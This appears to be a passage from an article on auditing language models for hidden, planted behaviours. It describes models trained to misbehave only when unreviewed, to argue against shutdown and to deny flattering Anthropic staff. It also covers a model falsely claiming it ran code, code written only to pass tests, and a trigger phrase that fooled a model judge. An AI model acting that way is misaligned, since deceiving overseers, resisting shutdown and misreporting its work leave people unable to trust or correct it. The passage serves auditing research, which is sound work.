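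In their cleanest test, they trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the instructions indicated that nobody would review the responses. For instance, one ignored dangers in the user's plans, and another argued against being shut down. Each had a control model that behaved well under the same instructions. Ten standard prompting attacks failed to distinguish the models from their controls. After they trained 5% of the weights, all five models showed the hidden behaviour more strongly than their controls.

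The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary Qwen3-14B they were based on. The examples didn't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. For the model sceptical of AI regulation, the examples showed an assistant that dismissed internal safety checks and urged faster deployment. But Kane and colleagues had chosen the seven partly because they displayed their planted behaviour clearly, so the method may do worse on the other AuditBench models.

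Two further tests involved behaviours that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation. Training 15–25% of the weights brought this out in single responses, but not in Qwen or OLMo models of similar size. In the other test, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B quickly learned to claim that it had run code when it had not. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for lashing out at the user and for recommending hard drugs. A large automated search had previously found prompts that triggered the false claims about running code, but none that triggered the other two behaviours.

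The last comparison is weaker than the others because the behaviours differ in more than whether the model already has them. Safety training probably discourages recommending drugs more strongly than pretending to have run code, so a model could learn the pretence faster even if it had never done it before. The five-model test avoids this problem by using the same behaviour on a closely matched control model, but auditors of a new commercial model rarely have such a control.

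Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the method with alternatives in a realistic audit. The method also doesn't identify the condition under which a behaviour appears. An auditor could use it to pick out behaviours that the model learned suspiciously fast, then search for strings that trigger them.

### When the auditor can't name the output

A trigger search needs a target output. An NLI classifier has three labels, so an auditor can search for triggers that produce each one. A chat model can behave in too many ways for that, and few auditors would think to search for strings that make it defend the dignity of inanimate objects, one of AuditBench's 14 behaviours.

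The best reply is to use a broader target, such as another language model's rating of how concerning each response is. The search would look for strings that raise this rating, so the auditor would need only a general idea of what counts as concerning. Limited-parameter fine-tuning has succeeded with loosely related examples, which suggests that an approximate description can be enough for some methods.

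This would make the search slower, because it would have to generate responses for each candidate string, as the evolutionary search on Qwen did for whole prompts. The rating depends on complete responses, and its gradient can't pass back to the trigger through tokens chosen one at a time. The search would also miss whatever the rater fails to notice. Petri selects conversations by how concerning and bizarre they are, and the agent did slightly worse overall with Petri's summaries than without them.

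### When the condition is a meaning

Many conditions that set off hidden behaviour have no fixed wording. For example, a model that flatters Anthropic's researchers may react to a job title, an email signature or a remark about a colleague.

However, a condition based on meaning can still have a universal trigger. "I work at Anthropic" would probably make that model praise almost any work the user submitted. A search only has to find one such sentence, because the auditor can then try paraphrases to learn how general the condition is. Random token strings are a poor starting point for such a search. Zhao and colleagues instead searched 1.5 million short texts for those most similar to the triggers they already knew. They found "Let's do this step by step.", which GPT-4o, acting as a judge, accepted as a correct answer to half of the GSM8K problems.

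The model may also reveal the condition if the auditor lets it write the user's side of the conversation. When AuditBench's agent did this with the flattering model, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. The agent rarely found the behaviour with chat alone, but with this tool and the helper it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations. Both versions had learned from examples to deny the behaviour.

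A fixed string is less likely to reveal a behaviour that depends on the course of a conversation or the nature of the task. Gemma's apparent distress, for example, builds up over several turns. A model that writes code to pass specific tests does so when the problem is impossible, and no prefix makes every problem impossible. As with lexical overlap, a fixed string isn't enough, and an auditor would have to search over whole conversations or tasks.

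### When nobody can read the string

Even a successful search may return something like "whoa boggle righto hah", and restricting the search to fluent text doesn't reliably make the result easier to interpret.

With a chat model, the auditor can instead read what the model writes after the string. If a meaningless prefix makes the model recommend its own developer's products, the auditor can see the problem in the responses. The auditor can then look for ordinary situations that produce the same responses. If there are none, the string may have exposed a weakness that matters only to attackers.

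For reward models, however, even a meaningless string that scores highly is a useful finding, because a policy trained against the reward model could learn to produce similar text. The developer can correct the reward model or watch for such text during training without knowing why the string scores highly.
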